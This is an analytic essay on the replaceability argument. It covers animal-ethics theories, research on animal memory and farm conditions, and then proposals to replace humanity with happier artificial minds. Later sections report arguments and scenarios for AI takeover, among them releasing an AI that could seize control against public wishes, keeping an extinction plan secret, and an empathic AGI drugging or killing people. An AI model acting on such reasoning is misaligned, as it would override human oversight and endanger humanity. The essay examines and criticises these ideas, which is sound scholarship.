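McMahan thinks moral status depends on psychological capacities and comes in degrees, so constraints are weaker for beings with simpler minds. On his view, inflicting a given harm on a person is worse than inflicting the same harm on an animal that is not self-conscious. There may be no constraint against killing a fetus, but there are constraints against injuring one in ways that will harm it later, when its status is higher.

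The cow's interest in living, at 10 units, and the constraint against killing her are therefore both weak. If the constraint only doubled the amount needed to justify killing her, from 10 units to 20, two successors would be enough, since each counts for 12.5. McMahan gives no such figures, but these fit his conclusion that some animals are replaceable.

Regan would reject the ranking, since he thought all subjects-of-a-life have equal inherent value. Christine Korsgaard offers another basis for constraints that cover animals. In Sebo's summary of her chapter in Višak and Garner's collection, she argues that when we treat what matters to us as mattering absolutely, we commit ourselves to treating what matters to any being the same way, including animals that can't reason. On her reading, Kant's philosophy therefore supports moral and legal rights for animals, although Kant himself denied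 that animals are ends in themselves.

If the constraint against killing were equally strong for every animal, it would protect the cow from replacement as firmly as it protects the woman. It would also forbid killing a chimpanzee to save two children, which McMahan thinks permissible, or a mouse to save a hospital full of people. Very few people could accept the result about the mouse. But McMahan's ranking has an implication for human infants that is not much easier to accept. Infants' capacities are no greater than those of many animals, so the constraint against killing a newborn orphan would be no stronger than the constraint against killing an animal with a similar mind.

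## Whether real animals and farms fit the argument

Singer's exemption for persons and McMahan's discount for weak psychological links both depend on what animals' minds are like. The replaceability argument also has factual premises that may not hold on real farms.

### What a jay remembers

In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published the best-known experiment on animals' memory of past events. They worked with scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. The birds prefer wax worms to peanuts, but the worms rot and the peanuts keep. Each jay hid worms on one side of a sand-filled tray and peanuts on the other, five days apart, and could search the tray four hours after the second hiding. Of the birds that had learned that worms rot, 80% looked for the worms first when they had hidden them recently, and all looked for the peanuts first when the worms were five days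 old. The experimenters had emptied the tray and changed the sand before the search, so the birds had no food to see or smell.

The jays don't seem to have forgotten where the old worms were. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, explains that other jays, which had only ever dug up fresh worms, searched for worms after either delay.

The jays seem to have known what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago. Psychologists call this episodic-like memory, after episodic memory, which is a person's recollection of events they have lived through. But a jay might know these facts about its worms without recollecting hiding them. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, points out that we can know what happened in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776 without remembering it.

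Researchers can test for recollection by asking an animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorise. In one experiment Zentall describes, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. In a separate task, they learned that vertical lines led to food and horizontal lines did not. When the red and green lights then appeared without warning after this second task, the birds chose correctly about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was over 80% when the lines had led them to expect the opposite of what happened.

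Rats have passed a harder version of this test. They first learned to pick out the third-from-last smell in a series. Later, while the rats were looking for food under scented lids in a maze, the experimenters unexpectedly gave them the same test on the smells they had just come across, and every rat chose correctly. It is hard to see how they could have done this without going back over the sequence in memory. Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding*, report that Eurasian jays can also recall details that did not matter to them at the time.

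Some other results are less impressive. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* (2011), Dekleva, Dufour and colleagues hid two foods that disappeared at different rates. Their chimpanzees relied on a simple association with locations instead of working out which food would still be there. In chickadees, another food-hiding bird, the pattern of brain activity from hiding a seed returns when the bird digs it up. But in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?* (2025), Smulders and Cheng note that the pattern seems to return only once the bird has started digging, so the place may be prompting the memory.

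The original jay experiment has also been hard to repeat cleanly. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, added two trays in which the birds had never hidden anything. If the jays were just forgetting the worms, they should search all the other trays equally after a long delay. Only four of eleven birds finished the experiment. After four hours, all four went to the worm tray first. After 76 hours, one started with the nuts, one with the worms and two with the unused trays, which is about what we would expect from birds that had forgotten. Over the whole search, the birds searched the nut tray most, as the researchers had predicted, but most of the statistical tests found no significant difference. The sample was too small for the results to confirm or undermine the earlier work.

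How much this matters depends on why we care about memory. McMahan counts lasting beliefs, as well as memories, as links to the future, so a jay that merely *knows* where its worms are has some link to the bird that will eat them. Some of these links may last for months, since Clark's nutcrackers survive the winter largely on food they hid the season before. For Singer, such knowledge isn't enough, because a bird can know where its food is without thinking of itself as the one who hid it.

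### Planning tomorrow's breakfast

*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes a 2007 experiment in which Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether scrub jays look ahead. Eight jays went without food overnight and spent each morning in one of two rooms, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. After three mornings in each, the birds got whole pine nuts in the evening for the first time and could hide them in either room. They hid three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, the jays got peanuts in one room and dog kibble in the other, and they tended to stock each room with the food it lacked.

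The birds had only one chance to hide food in each experiment, so they couldn't have learned from earlier rewards. But a simpler explanation than planning is that jays may tend to put food where they have not seen that kind before. Spreading food out like this would protect it from thieves.

Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) tested the two explanations against each other in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. Nine Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A room that had served peanuts twice and macadamias once was therefore due to serve macadamias next. A jay that evens out its supplies should add macadamias there, since they had been scarcer, while a jay that plans should add peanuts. The birds instead spread their food about equally across the rooms, and did the same in a second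 experiment in which the rooms offered either food or nothing.

This study used a different species and a more complicated schedule, so it doesn't show that Raby's jays weren't planning. Zentall also cites evidence of planning in apes and ravens. But the case that scrub jays plan for tomorrow's hunger is weaker than it looked in 2007. Even if it holds up, it shows foresight only about the next morning, whereas the woman in the example may be planning decades ahead.

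### Mirrors and farmed species

The usual test of self-recognition is to put a mark somewhere an animal can see only in a mirror and watch whether it touches the mark on its own body. Chimpanzees often pass. Cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, have also passed by scraping their throats after seeing a mark there, though critics suggest that the fish took the mark for a parasite. Pigs can learn to use a mirror to find hidden food, but this shows only that they understand how the reflection relates to the room.

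The mirror test is weak evidence about whether death harms an animal, because an animal could recognise its body in a mirror without any idea that this body will exist next month. An animal that relies mainly on smell could also fail the test despite having a rich sense of its own past.

The famous memory experiments rarely involve the animals that people eat most. Hens show very limited foresight, in that they can learn to wait some seconds for a larger helping of food. *Thinking chickens*, a 2017 review of research on the domestic chicken, turns to pigeons and scrub jays when it discusses episodic memory. We can't assume that a hen has a jay's memory, because jays depend on remembering food they have hidden and hens don't hide food. But the lack of a good test for hens, cows or salmon doesn't show that they live entirely in the present.

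### Short lives on real farms

Farmers kill most animals very early in life. These are rough figures for intensive farms:

| Animal | Usual age at slaughter | How long it could live |
|---|---|---|
| Meat chicken | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| Pig | 6 months | 15 years |
| Beef steer | 18 months | 20 years |
| Dairy cow | 5 years | 20 years |

The figure of six years is high for a modern meat chicken. Breeders have selected these birds for fast growth, which has weakened their hearts and legs, and many would die young even in a sanctuary. Slaughter may therefore deprive them of less life than it would an ordinary hen, but only because breeding has already shortened the lives they could have had. Delon notes that farms selling "humane" meat let their animals live only slightly longer, because letting them live out their natural span would make the meat far more expensive.

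On the total view, a short life is no problem in itself. But replacing a chicken that would have lived six more years takes 52 chickens living six weeks each in succession, and each of them goes through catching, transport and slaughter. Suppose that slaughter causes a cow one unit of pain and fear. If a farmer kills and replaces a cow every two years for ten years, the cows have 50 units of happiness and 5 units of pain between them. A single cow who lives for those ten years and is then slaughtered has the same happiness but only 1 unit of pain, so replacement produces a lower total.

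A bad death can outweigh the enjoyment in a very short life. If a chicken enjoyed life as much as the farmer's cow does, at 5 units a year, it would gain less than 0.6 units in six weeks. A death that reduced this total by one unit would make its life worse than neutral overall.

Slaughterhouses are supposed to knock animals unconscious before cutting their throats, but the stunning sometimes fails. A bolt fired at the wrong angle can leave a steer conscious. Chickens hanging upside down on a moving line sometimes lift their heads and miss the electrified water meant to stun them. Many large plants stun pigs with carbon dioxide, which makes them gasp and try to escape before they pass out, so even successful stunning can be distressing. Small farms do not necessarily avoid these problems. Delon observes that animals raised for sale nearly always end up in a slaughterhouse, that mobile slaughter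 units have limited use, and that home slaughter by amateurs can be gruesome.

Better equipment could prevent much of this suffering, but the killing of surplus young is a different problem for the argument. Male chicks from egg-laying breeds lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be profitable as meat, so hatcheries usually kill them within about a day of hatching. (Some hatcheries now identify male embryos before they hatch, and some European countries restrict the killing of chicks.) About half of all chicks are male, so roughly one dies for each hen that goes on to lay. Nothing replaces the male chick, because the hen already exists and no other chick gets to live because he dies. A defender of egg farming can say that the hen's happiness makes up for the chick's death when we judge the whole business together, as Hare proposed, but that defense does not rely on replacement. Delon points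 out that farms also discard male calves and females past their productive years, so the difficulty affects dairy as well as eggs.

### Judging whether a life is worth living

The argument's first premise is that the animal has more well-being than suffering. Animal-welfare researchers study this by offering animals a choice between conditions and measuring how hard they will work for one of them, for instance by pushing a weighted door. They also record injuries, lameness, early deaths and signs of stress, such as a sow biting the same bar over and over. Play and relaxed contact with other animals count as evidence of well-being.

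These methods are good at showing that one farm is better than another, but much less good at finding the zero point, above which a life is better than no life at all. A hen that works hard to reach a nest wants the nest, but this doesn't show whether her life without one is bad overall or just less good. Her behavior also doesn't show how many hours of dust-bathing make up for an hour with a broken bone, so someone still has to make that judgment.

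In extreme cases, most people who look at the evidence feel able to judge whether an animal's life is worth living. Good Structures' *Which animal products cause the most animal suffering and deaths* adds up the days animals spend on American farms for each type of food. Factory-farmed chickens and farmed fish make up so much of the total that its author is comfortable describing the days counted as days of suffering. That description depends on a judgement about the animals' conditions, which the count does not establish. The judgement is much less obvious for a beef steer that spends most of its life on grass, and Delon lists castration, cutting off tails and separating mothers from their young among the things even careful farms often do.

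If an animal's life is bad, the argument counts against replacing it. Suppose a sow has 2 units more suffering than happiness each year and would live another ten years. Killing her painlessly would prevent 20 units of net suffering, but an identical sow put in her place would suffer the same amount. The total view would then recommend leaving the sty empty, unless better conditions could give the sow a good life.

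### The animals that farming displaces

The premise that nobody else ends up worse off usually brings to mind neighbours and grieving relatives, but it also covers wild animals such as mice and birds. In "Human Diets and Animal Welfare: The Illogic of the Larder" (2005), Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan argue that many farm animals probably don't have lives worth living, and that others take up land on which more wild animals could have lived. Reducing Suffering, a website about the suffering of wild animals, reports their estimate that an extra hectare of crops prevents 30 years of mammal and bird life.

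Suppose the farmer's cow eats what half a hectare produces. For each year she lives, which is worth 5 units, wild mammals and birds then lose a total of 15 years of life. If a year in the life of a vole or a finch is worth more than a third of a unit, the world would contain more happiness without the farm.

This is an objection to keeping the farm going. It doesn't bear directly on the choice between killing the cow and sparing her, because if the farmer spares her, she will go on eating from the same half hectare. Matheny and Chan add a third option, which is to breed no successor and let the land go wild. Someone who holds the total view has to consider this option, as well as Matheny and Chan's further point that the resources that go into meat could support many more animals if people used them differently.

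According to the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2013), Matheny and Chan's figures imply that eating chicken increases the number of birds and mammals, because farms hold so many chickens, while eating other meats reduces it. Chicken therefore does best by this count, even though chickens have some of the worst lives. Including reptiles and amphibians could make the estimated losses of wild animals many times greater.

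The calculation also assumes that wild animals' lives are good. Many starve or get eaten soon after birth, and some people who worry about animal suffering believe that life in the wild is mostly bad. If they are right, Reflective Disequilibrium points out, displacing wild animals would be a benefit, which could favour eating more meat. The blog itself is agnostic about whether wild lives are good or bad. Dying takes up only a small part of even a short life, and the animals that die youngest tend to have the simplest nervous systems, so they may suffer less.

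Fields also may not contain less life than whatever would otherwise grow there. A tropical rainforest produces about three times as much plant matter per square metre as cropland. But Reducing Suffering cites a study of the American Great Plains in which farming increased plant growth by about 10%, partly through fertiliser and irrigation, and more plants can feed more insects. At ten million insects per hectare, a 5% change in insect numbers on the half hectare that feeds an average American would create or prevent about 250,000 insect-years annually. If insects feel anything, that could outweigh everything that happens to the cow, and nobody knows whether the change is an increase or a decrease.

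Harvesting also kills animals that already live in the fields. The philosophers Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey estimate that plant farming kills roughly 7.3 billion wild animals. The magazine Anthropocene (2018) reports that they distrust this figure because the counts behind it came from particular species and harvesting methods, and one Australian study seems to have relied on a mistaken view of how mouse populations rise and fall. Most farm animals eat crops too, so eating meat usually adds to harvest deaths. Some people conclude that careful meat-eaters may still kill fewer animals than vegans do, which could be true of those who eat only cattle raised on pasture. Reducing Suffering cites a rough estimate from Steven Davis that harvests kill about 15 mice per hectare each year, which is seven or eight mice for the average American, who also eats about 30 land animals and 225 fish.

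### Which findings could change someone's mind

McMahan's account is the most sensitive to research on memory. In the earlier calculation, the cow's links to her future averaged 0.2, and a successor needed a life worth 70 units to make up for killing her. The successor would need only 50 units if cows had no such links, and 100 if the links averaged 0.5. No experiment measures these links on a scale from 0 to 1, but good evidence that cows remember particular events from years ago should raise the estimate of their strength.

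Singer's earlier view depends more on planning. Convincing evidence that pigs make plans for next week would move them closer to persons, and so make replacing them harder to justify. Such evidence would matter less to Lamey's argument in *A View to a Kill* (2019). He assumes for the sake of argument that animals have no desires about the future and no idea of themselves as lasting through time, and argues from their time-relative interests that killing them still needs a justification. For Bradley, whether a painless death harms an animal depends only on whether it had more good than bad ahead of it. A crippled chicken may not, in which case a painless death does not harm it.

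A utilitarian who holds the total view can ignore most of the research on memory, except where it shows that an animal can enjoy or suffer more than we thought. But he should care a lot about failed stunning, bad living conditions and displaced wildlife, because these determine whether replacing animals maintains total welfare. Višak would count a mouse killed by the harvester, since it already exists, but not the mice that would have lived if the field had been a wood. Regan could extend rights to more species if there were evidence that they have memory and foresight, but he would not withdraw any rights because slaughter was painless. An Epicurean thinks that only the pain of slaughter harms the animal, so he would see no harm to it in painless slaughter.

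No amount of research would settle some disagreements. Suppose we learned that a particular cow had a happy life, felt nothing when she died, and had an equally happy successor, on land that wild animals would not have used. Kagan and Višak could agree on all of this, but Kagan would still count the successor's happiness towards making up for the killing, and Višak would not.

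## Replacing humanity with happier artificial minds

The replaceability argument applies to any number of victims. If a new life can make up for a killing, eight billion new lives can make up for eight billion killings. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that a utilitarian apparently "cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive" as long as equally happy people take their place. The replacements needn't be human, and in most recent versions of the argument they are artificial minds.

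### Killing everyone for a slightly better world

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) describes a case, Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can kill all humans, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with new beings such as brains in vats or sentient machines. The future would then contain slightly more well-being than if the original beings had lived. Traditional utilitarianism, his name for the total view with happiness and suffering weighted equally, implies that the killing would be right. In a second case, Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world without suffering. The theory implies that killing them would still be right if their successors had a little more well-being in total.

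Knutsson uses these cases to defend negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Since the 1950s, critics have objected that this view implies we should kill everyone painlessly, because the dead don't suffer. Many of these critics favoured traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism also implies we should kill everyone in some situations, so the objection gives them no reason to prefer it.

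Traditional utilitarians might say that their theory recommends killing and replacing us less often than negative utilitarianism does, since a happy enough future would protect us. But in some cases only their theory recommends it. Suppose humanity's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while the successors' would contain 300 and 200. If these are the only options, a traditional utilitarian must kill and replace us, because the balance of happiness over suffering would rise from 60 to 100. A negative utilitarian must leave us alone, because suffering would rise from 40 to 200.

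Knutsson seems right that both theories face the problem. He also thinks it is worse for traditional utilitarianism, because killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. His examples are putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to attack a crowd, but in both cases the one who dies is suffering or dangerous. Negative utilitarianism also implies that we should kill everyone in a paradise to prevent one brief, mild pain, which is much harder to defend. Knutsson believes that positive well-being does not exist, so for him the successors' happiness could never count in favour of anything. Readers who think they have experienced positive well-being will probably give that happiness more weight.

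Some utilitarians welcome the idea of successors to humanity. Knutsson quotes the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who asks why we would not step down for wiser and happier beings and imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson allows that Tännsjö may have a slow and peaceful handover in mind.

### When nobody is left to grieve

The grief and fear that a single killing causes can raise the number of units needed to replace the woman in the example from 400 to 500. But if everyone dies at the same moment, nobody is left to mourn or to worry about being next. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines a machine far more intelligent than any human that kills everyone instantly and without warning. In that case, 400 units for each person like her would cover the victims' own losses. By this reckoning, it takes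 fewer units to replace each victim when everyone dies than when only one person does.

Killing everyone also prevents the existence of all the happy people who would have descended from us. On the total view, the successors' well-being has to match what that whole future would have contained, as well as what was lost from the lives cut short. The total required is therefore larger, perhaps enormously so, but a long-lived and happy population of machines could still reach it.

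In a slower or more public extinction, people might know that humanity was ending. Torres argues that they would then feel a despair that ordinary disasters don't cause, because they could no longer tell each other that it wasn't the end of the world. But for a utilitarian who is otherwise convinced that humanity should be replaced, this despair could be a reason to keep the plan secret.

Hare's everyday rule against killing is not a much better defence. Knutsson replies that a choice with such huge stakes is a strong candidate for a case where Hare would want us to calculate. Even if someone with the best character would refuse to kill, the killing could still be the right act by utilitarian standards.

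The practical replies are stronger:

- **Error.** An attempt could fail and leave neither humans nor happy successors. It could also produce vast numbers of miserable ones.
- **Cooperation.** Someone who compromises with people who hold other values is more likely to achieve at least his main goals. Someone who plans to kill everyone gives them all a reason to stop him.
- **Moral uncertainty.** A utilitarian who admits that he could be wrong about ethics has some reason to avoid an act that most other theories condemn.

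These are good reasons for anyone alive today, and Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly the best one for a traditional utilitarian. But the first two would matter little to an agent that was certain to succeed and needed nobody's help, so only doubt about utilitarianism itself would still restrain it.

### Digital super-beneficiaries

Knutsson's successors need to be only slightly better off than we are. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could be immensely better off. They start from the "utility monster", an imaginary being that the philosopher Robert Nozick used in 1974 to challenge utilitarianism. It gets so much more well-being from every resource than anyone else that a utilitarian should apparently give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could really be like this, and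 prefer the politer term "super-beneficiaries". They assume that suitably designed AI can be conscious.

Digital minds might need much less energy than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware could also let a mind experience thousands of years in one calendar year, and anyone with spare hardware could copy a mind in moments.

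Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than we can. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason why our pains are more intense than our pleasures. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its chances to reproduce within seconds, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance. For those who think well-being consists in satisfied desires, they could create minds that want only something trivial, such as for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars. (On Singer's old debit view, this would add nothing good.)

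If super-beneficiaries already exist, the prior existence view counts them too. A simple utilitarian should then transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish" once humans are no longer useful. This might not involve killing anyone. Humans could become unable to afford food and land, so a moral constraint on killing would give them little protection.

Ordinary ideas of fairness could produce a similar result. Suppose a government pays an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds. If digital minds multiply quickly, the budget is split among so many recipients that each payment falls below what a human needs to survive. They could also outvote us. We could limit how fast they reproduce, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would probably limit human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

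Digital minds could also be victims of replacement. A company could delete an old one and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make this common. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived for a very long time, these minds would have an especially strong claim to longer lives.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would think this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They estimate that humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01% would be a hundred times what humanity has now. Both sides therefore have reason to accept the deal in advance, whether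 because they doubt their own moral views, respect other people's, or fear losing a conflict.

The deal is hard to keep once one side no longer needs the other. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. However, they worry about designing someone's preferences to secure their consent, which many people would object to doing to a child.

### Shiller's case for extinction without killing

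Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should die out and leave its resources to artificial beings with better lives. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
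2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfil.
3. The same resources will support much better lives if we use them for artificial beings.
4. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if different beings will exist as a result.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.
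6. So we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial beings.

Shiller calls the fourth step the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by starting from a claim most people accept, that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves. Since our choices also affect who will be born, a duty not to lower future well-being can only mean a duty not to choose the worse future. Shiller thinks that if we have this duty, we should also choose a better future when doing so requires little sacrifice from us. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if benefits could not offset harms.

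He proposes replacing humanity without killing anyone. Each generation could have fewer children than the last, or raise artificial children instead of biological ones. He rejects forcing this on people and doesn't want to stop anyone from having a child. He leaves open whether it would be wrong for us to carry on, and claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing" to do as a species.

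Nobody dies early in Shiller's scenario, so his argument doesn't depend on whether Epicurus was right about death. He can accept that a painless killing is a terrible harm and that killing one person to make room for another is never permissible.

Shiller's argument is also closer to Parfit's case of the two women than the farmer's is. If a couple have one artificial child instead of one biological child, the number of children stays the same, so McMahan's complaint about comparing different numbers doesn't apply. It does apply if Shiller's claim that efficient artificial beings would make our resources go much further means creating more of them. On the prior existence view, neither the biological nor the artificial children count, but many living people's wish for grandchildren does.

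Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life better. He replies that we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right ones. The second is that we should improve humans instead. He replies that designing a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing ours, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that diversity is valuable. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do. He adds that if the human species is valuable in itself, we could keep a "token number" of people in small communities.

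The claim about comfort is harder to assess. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, and that much of what we value would disappear with humanity. Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in their own lives if they knew extinction was near. Shiller thinks the last humans need not despair, because their artificial offspring would keep them company. That would help if they saw these beings as their children and heirs, but if they saw them as strangers taking their place, the harm to them might not be small.

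Shiller says that readers can also treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The most obvious one to reject is that machines can be conscious, but anyone who relies on rejecting it would have to change their mind about extinction if we built a conscious machine.

### Hong's case for keeping some humans

Most people who want humanity to survive would say that something besides well-being matters, or that some acts are wrong however much good they do. Frank Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to defend human survival without either claim, hoping to persuade philosophers who think only well-being has value.

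He first shows that few of their theories count against replacing us. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her well-being. Replacing her with the ten raises both total and average well-being. It also makes the world better according to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off, because ten very good lives still count for more than one fairly good life. If one replacement improves the world, so does the next, so these theories imply that the world would be better than it has ever been once no humans were left.

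The strict view that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone doesn't have this implication. But Hong points out that this view makes nearly all populations impossible to compare, so we can't use it to conclude that a world without humans would be worse.

His alternative, group prioritarianism, applies the idea of priority to groups instead of individuals. The more well-being a group already has, the less an extra unit for that group adds to the value of the world. He supports this with examples such as polar bears, whose survival many people would put ahead of a shopping mall that gave humans more happiness in total. In a simple version, the value of the world is

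*√(total well-being of humans) + √(total well-being of AIs)*

If AIs turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources. At 10,000 times, humans get 0.01%, the share Shulman and Bostrom suggested. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, humans get half however efficient the AIs are, because multiplying the AIs' well-being by 1,000 only adds a fixed amount to the value of the world.

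The square-root version protects humanity only weakly. If each percent of resources gives humans 1 unit of well-being and AIs 1,000, the best division has a value of about 316.4, while giving everything to the AIs has a value of about 316.2. Human extinction therefore lowers the value of the world by about 0.05%, and even a small extra benefit to the AIs could outweigh that loss. The logarithmic version is much more protective, but Hong has no independent argument for choosing it.

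Hong also has to explain what counts as a group. If everyone belongs to a group of one, his theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and AIs form a single group, it becomes the total view. He says that a group matters morally when belonging to it helps explain large differences in well-being. He adds that we can't compare populations that contain different groups, so dividing people into new groups doesn't count as improving the world. We then have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but once they exist, humans dying out would be worse than both groups surviving. Hong admits the unwelcome implication that creating a new group by oppressing people wouldn't make the world worse.

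Group prioritarianism also protects the human species but not individual humans. If someone kills the woman in the example and replaces her with an equally happy human, total human happiness stays the same and so, on this view, does the value of the world.

### The public dispute over AI successors

In 2025 and 2026, the debate spread beyond philosophers who were testing their theories. Torres's paper pointed out that the phrase "human extinction" is ambiguous. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under such definitions, machines could kill every member of our species without making humanity extinct. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even if one of them would be happy to see machines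 replace us.

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), the philosopher Murilo Vilaça replied that Torres had reviewed too little of the literature and relied on imagined scenarios instead of evidence. He also objected that Torres had linked an article he wrote with Andrea Lavazza to "digital eugenics". He and Lavazza had asked what kind of artificial successor could preserve some human value if our extinction were already unavoidable, and had not recommended replacing anyone. His complaint about the label seems fair, but it doesn't affect Torres's point about definitions.

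Other people do recommend it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter it was okay if humans didn't survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. A symposium on this theme naturally attracts sympathisers, so it doesn't show how common the view is in the industry.

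The reporter's own answer is that value is always value *to* someone, and humans are valuable to humans. A defender of replacement can reply that the successors' lives would be valuable to the successors. To resist that reply, the reporter needs something like Višak's argument that nobody misses out if we never create the successors.

*Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that utilitarians have too much influence at AI companies and that their theory could lead them to risk human extinction, even if they don't want humans to die. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the essay to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. If voters decided to keep AI under permanent human control, a utilitarian who thought this would prevent an enormous amount of future happiness might be tempted to release an AI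 that could take over, even if humans might not survive. Hendrycks thinks the 0.01% compromise shows that utilitarians would choose the AIs over humans if they could not have both.

Hendrycks cites two estimates, both guesses by one researcher, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. Critch thinks about 10% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us and to improve the universe. He thinks another 5% believe that AI will be fitter to survive and that we should accept our extinction, as most species eventually must. Hendrycks treats the larger group as evidence of utilitarian thinking, but a person need not be a utilitarian to believe that AI will be morally superior.

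Critch's figures are also easy to confuse with estimates of risk. In the same week, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported public alarm that AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A researcher who gives such an estimate may dread the catastrophe.

Hendrycks also points to personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has many utilitarian members. These ties don't show what anyone would do if human survival were at stake. Utilitarians also have their own strong reason to fear losing control of AI, because a system that wiped us out might feel nothing or be miserable, and no new happiness would replace the human happiness lost.

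That reason depends on what the AI would be like. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out that, for a total utilitarian, whether AIs share human preferences matters little in itself, provided the AIs matter morally and get what they want. So Hendrycks is right that the theory doesn't fundamentally favor humans, though he hasn't shown that its supporters in the industry would act on this.

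### Eigenism

Hendrycks proposes a replacement for utilitarianism, which Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, sets out in detail. On this theory, each of us should care about others in proportion to how much they share of the "pattern" that makes us who we are, such as our memories, values, relationships and projects:

*value of an outcome = the sum of each being's well-being × its connectedness to the one who is judging*

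Connectedness runs from 0 to 1. An egoist gives himself 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1. Hendrycks thinks the right view is between these two, so a parent may save her own child before two strangers. He also divides the credit for any part of the pattern among all who carry it. If only one friend remembers your childhood, she gets full credit for that part, but if a million AIs have the same general knowledge, each gets a millionth of the credit for it.

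A city or a species can have a pattern too. Hendrycks argues that the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a computer that feels thousands of times more pleasure than any human, because the computer has no part in the city's shared life. For the same reason, trillions of happy but interchangeable AIs would add little to the value of our future. New minds should join us gradually, by building relationships and a history with people.

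*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, replies to the paper and predates the AI Frontiers essay. It objects that similarity has no moral importance in itself. If two people are otherwise identical, it would be absurd to care more about the one who shares your favourite colour. It also argues that dividing credit among copies implies that if Bob is being tortured, torturing a million exact copies of him would not make things any worse.

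The blogger argues that Eigenism doesn't rule out replacement. If someone has many clones, the theory could favour killing them and creating one unique person whose life is barely worth living. It could also count killing people without replacing them as harmless, if their share of our concern passed to happier beings.

A calculation with Hendrycks's simplified formula supports that last point. In this example, a community consists of one human with 10 units of well-being and one AI with 100. Half of the community's pattern is culture that both carry, and the other half is memories that only the human has. Her connectedness is 0.75, because she gets full credit for the memories and half the credit for the culture. The AI's is 0.25. The outcome is worth 7.5 + 25 = 32.5. If the human dies painlessly, her memories are lost, but the AI gets all the credit for the culture. Its connectedness rises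 to 0.5, and the outcome is worth 50.

If the AI had shared only a tenth of the pattern, her death would have lowered the value from 14.5 to 10. Under this formula, her death therefore lowers the value when the AI has little in common with her, but can raise it when a much happier AI has absorbed enough of her culture.

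## Whether an AGI with hedonic empathy would replace humans

A machine might replace humanity without holding any moral theory. It could simply like other beings to feel good and dislike it when they feel bad. This concern for how much pleasure or displeasure others feel is called hedonic empathy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, has spent years working out how programmers might build in this trait, which sounds desirable in a powerful machine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, posted in July 2026, he warns that a machine with no other concern might drug us all or kill us.

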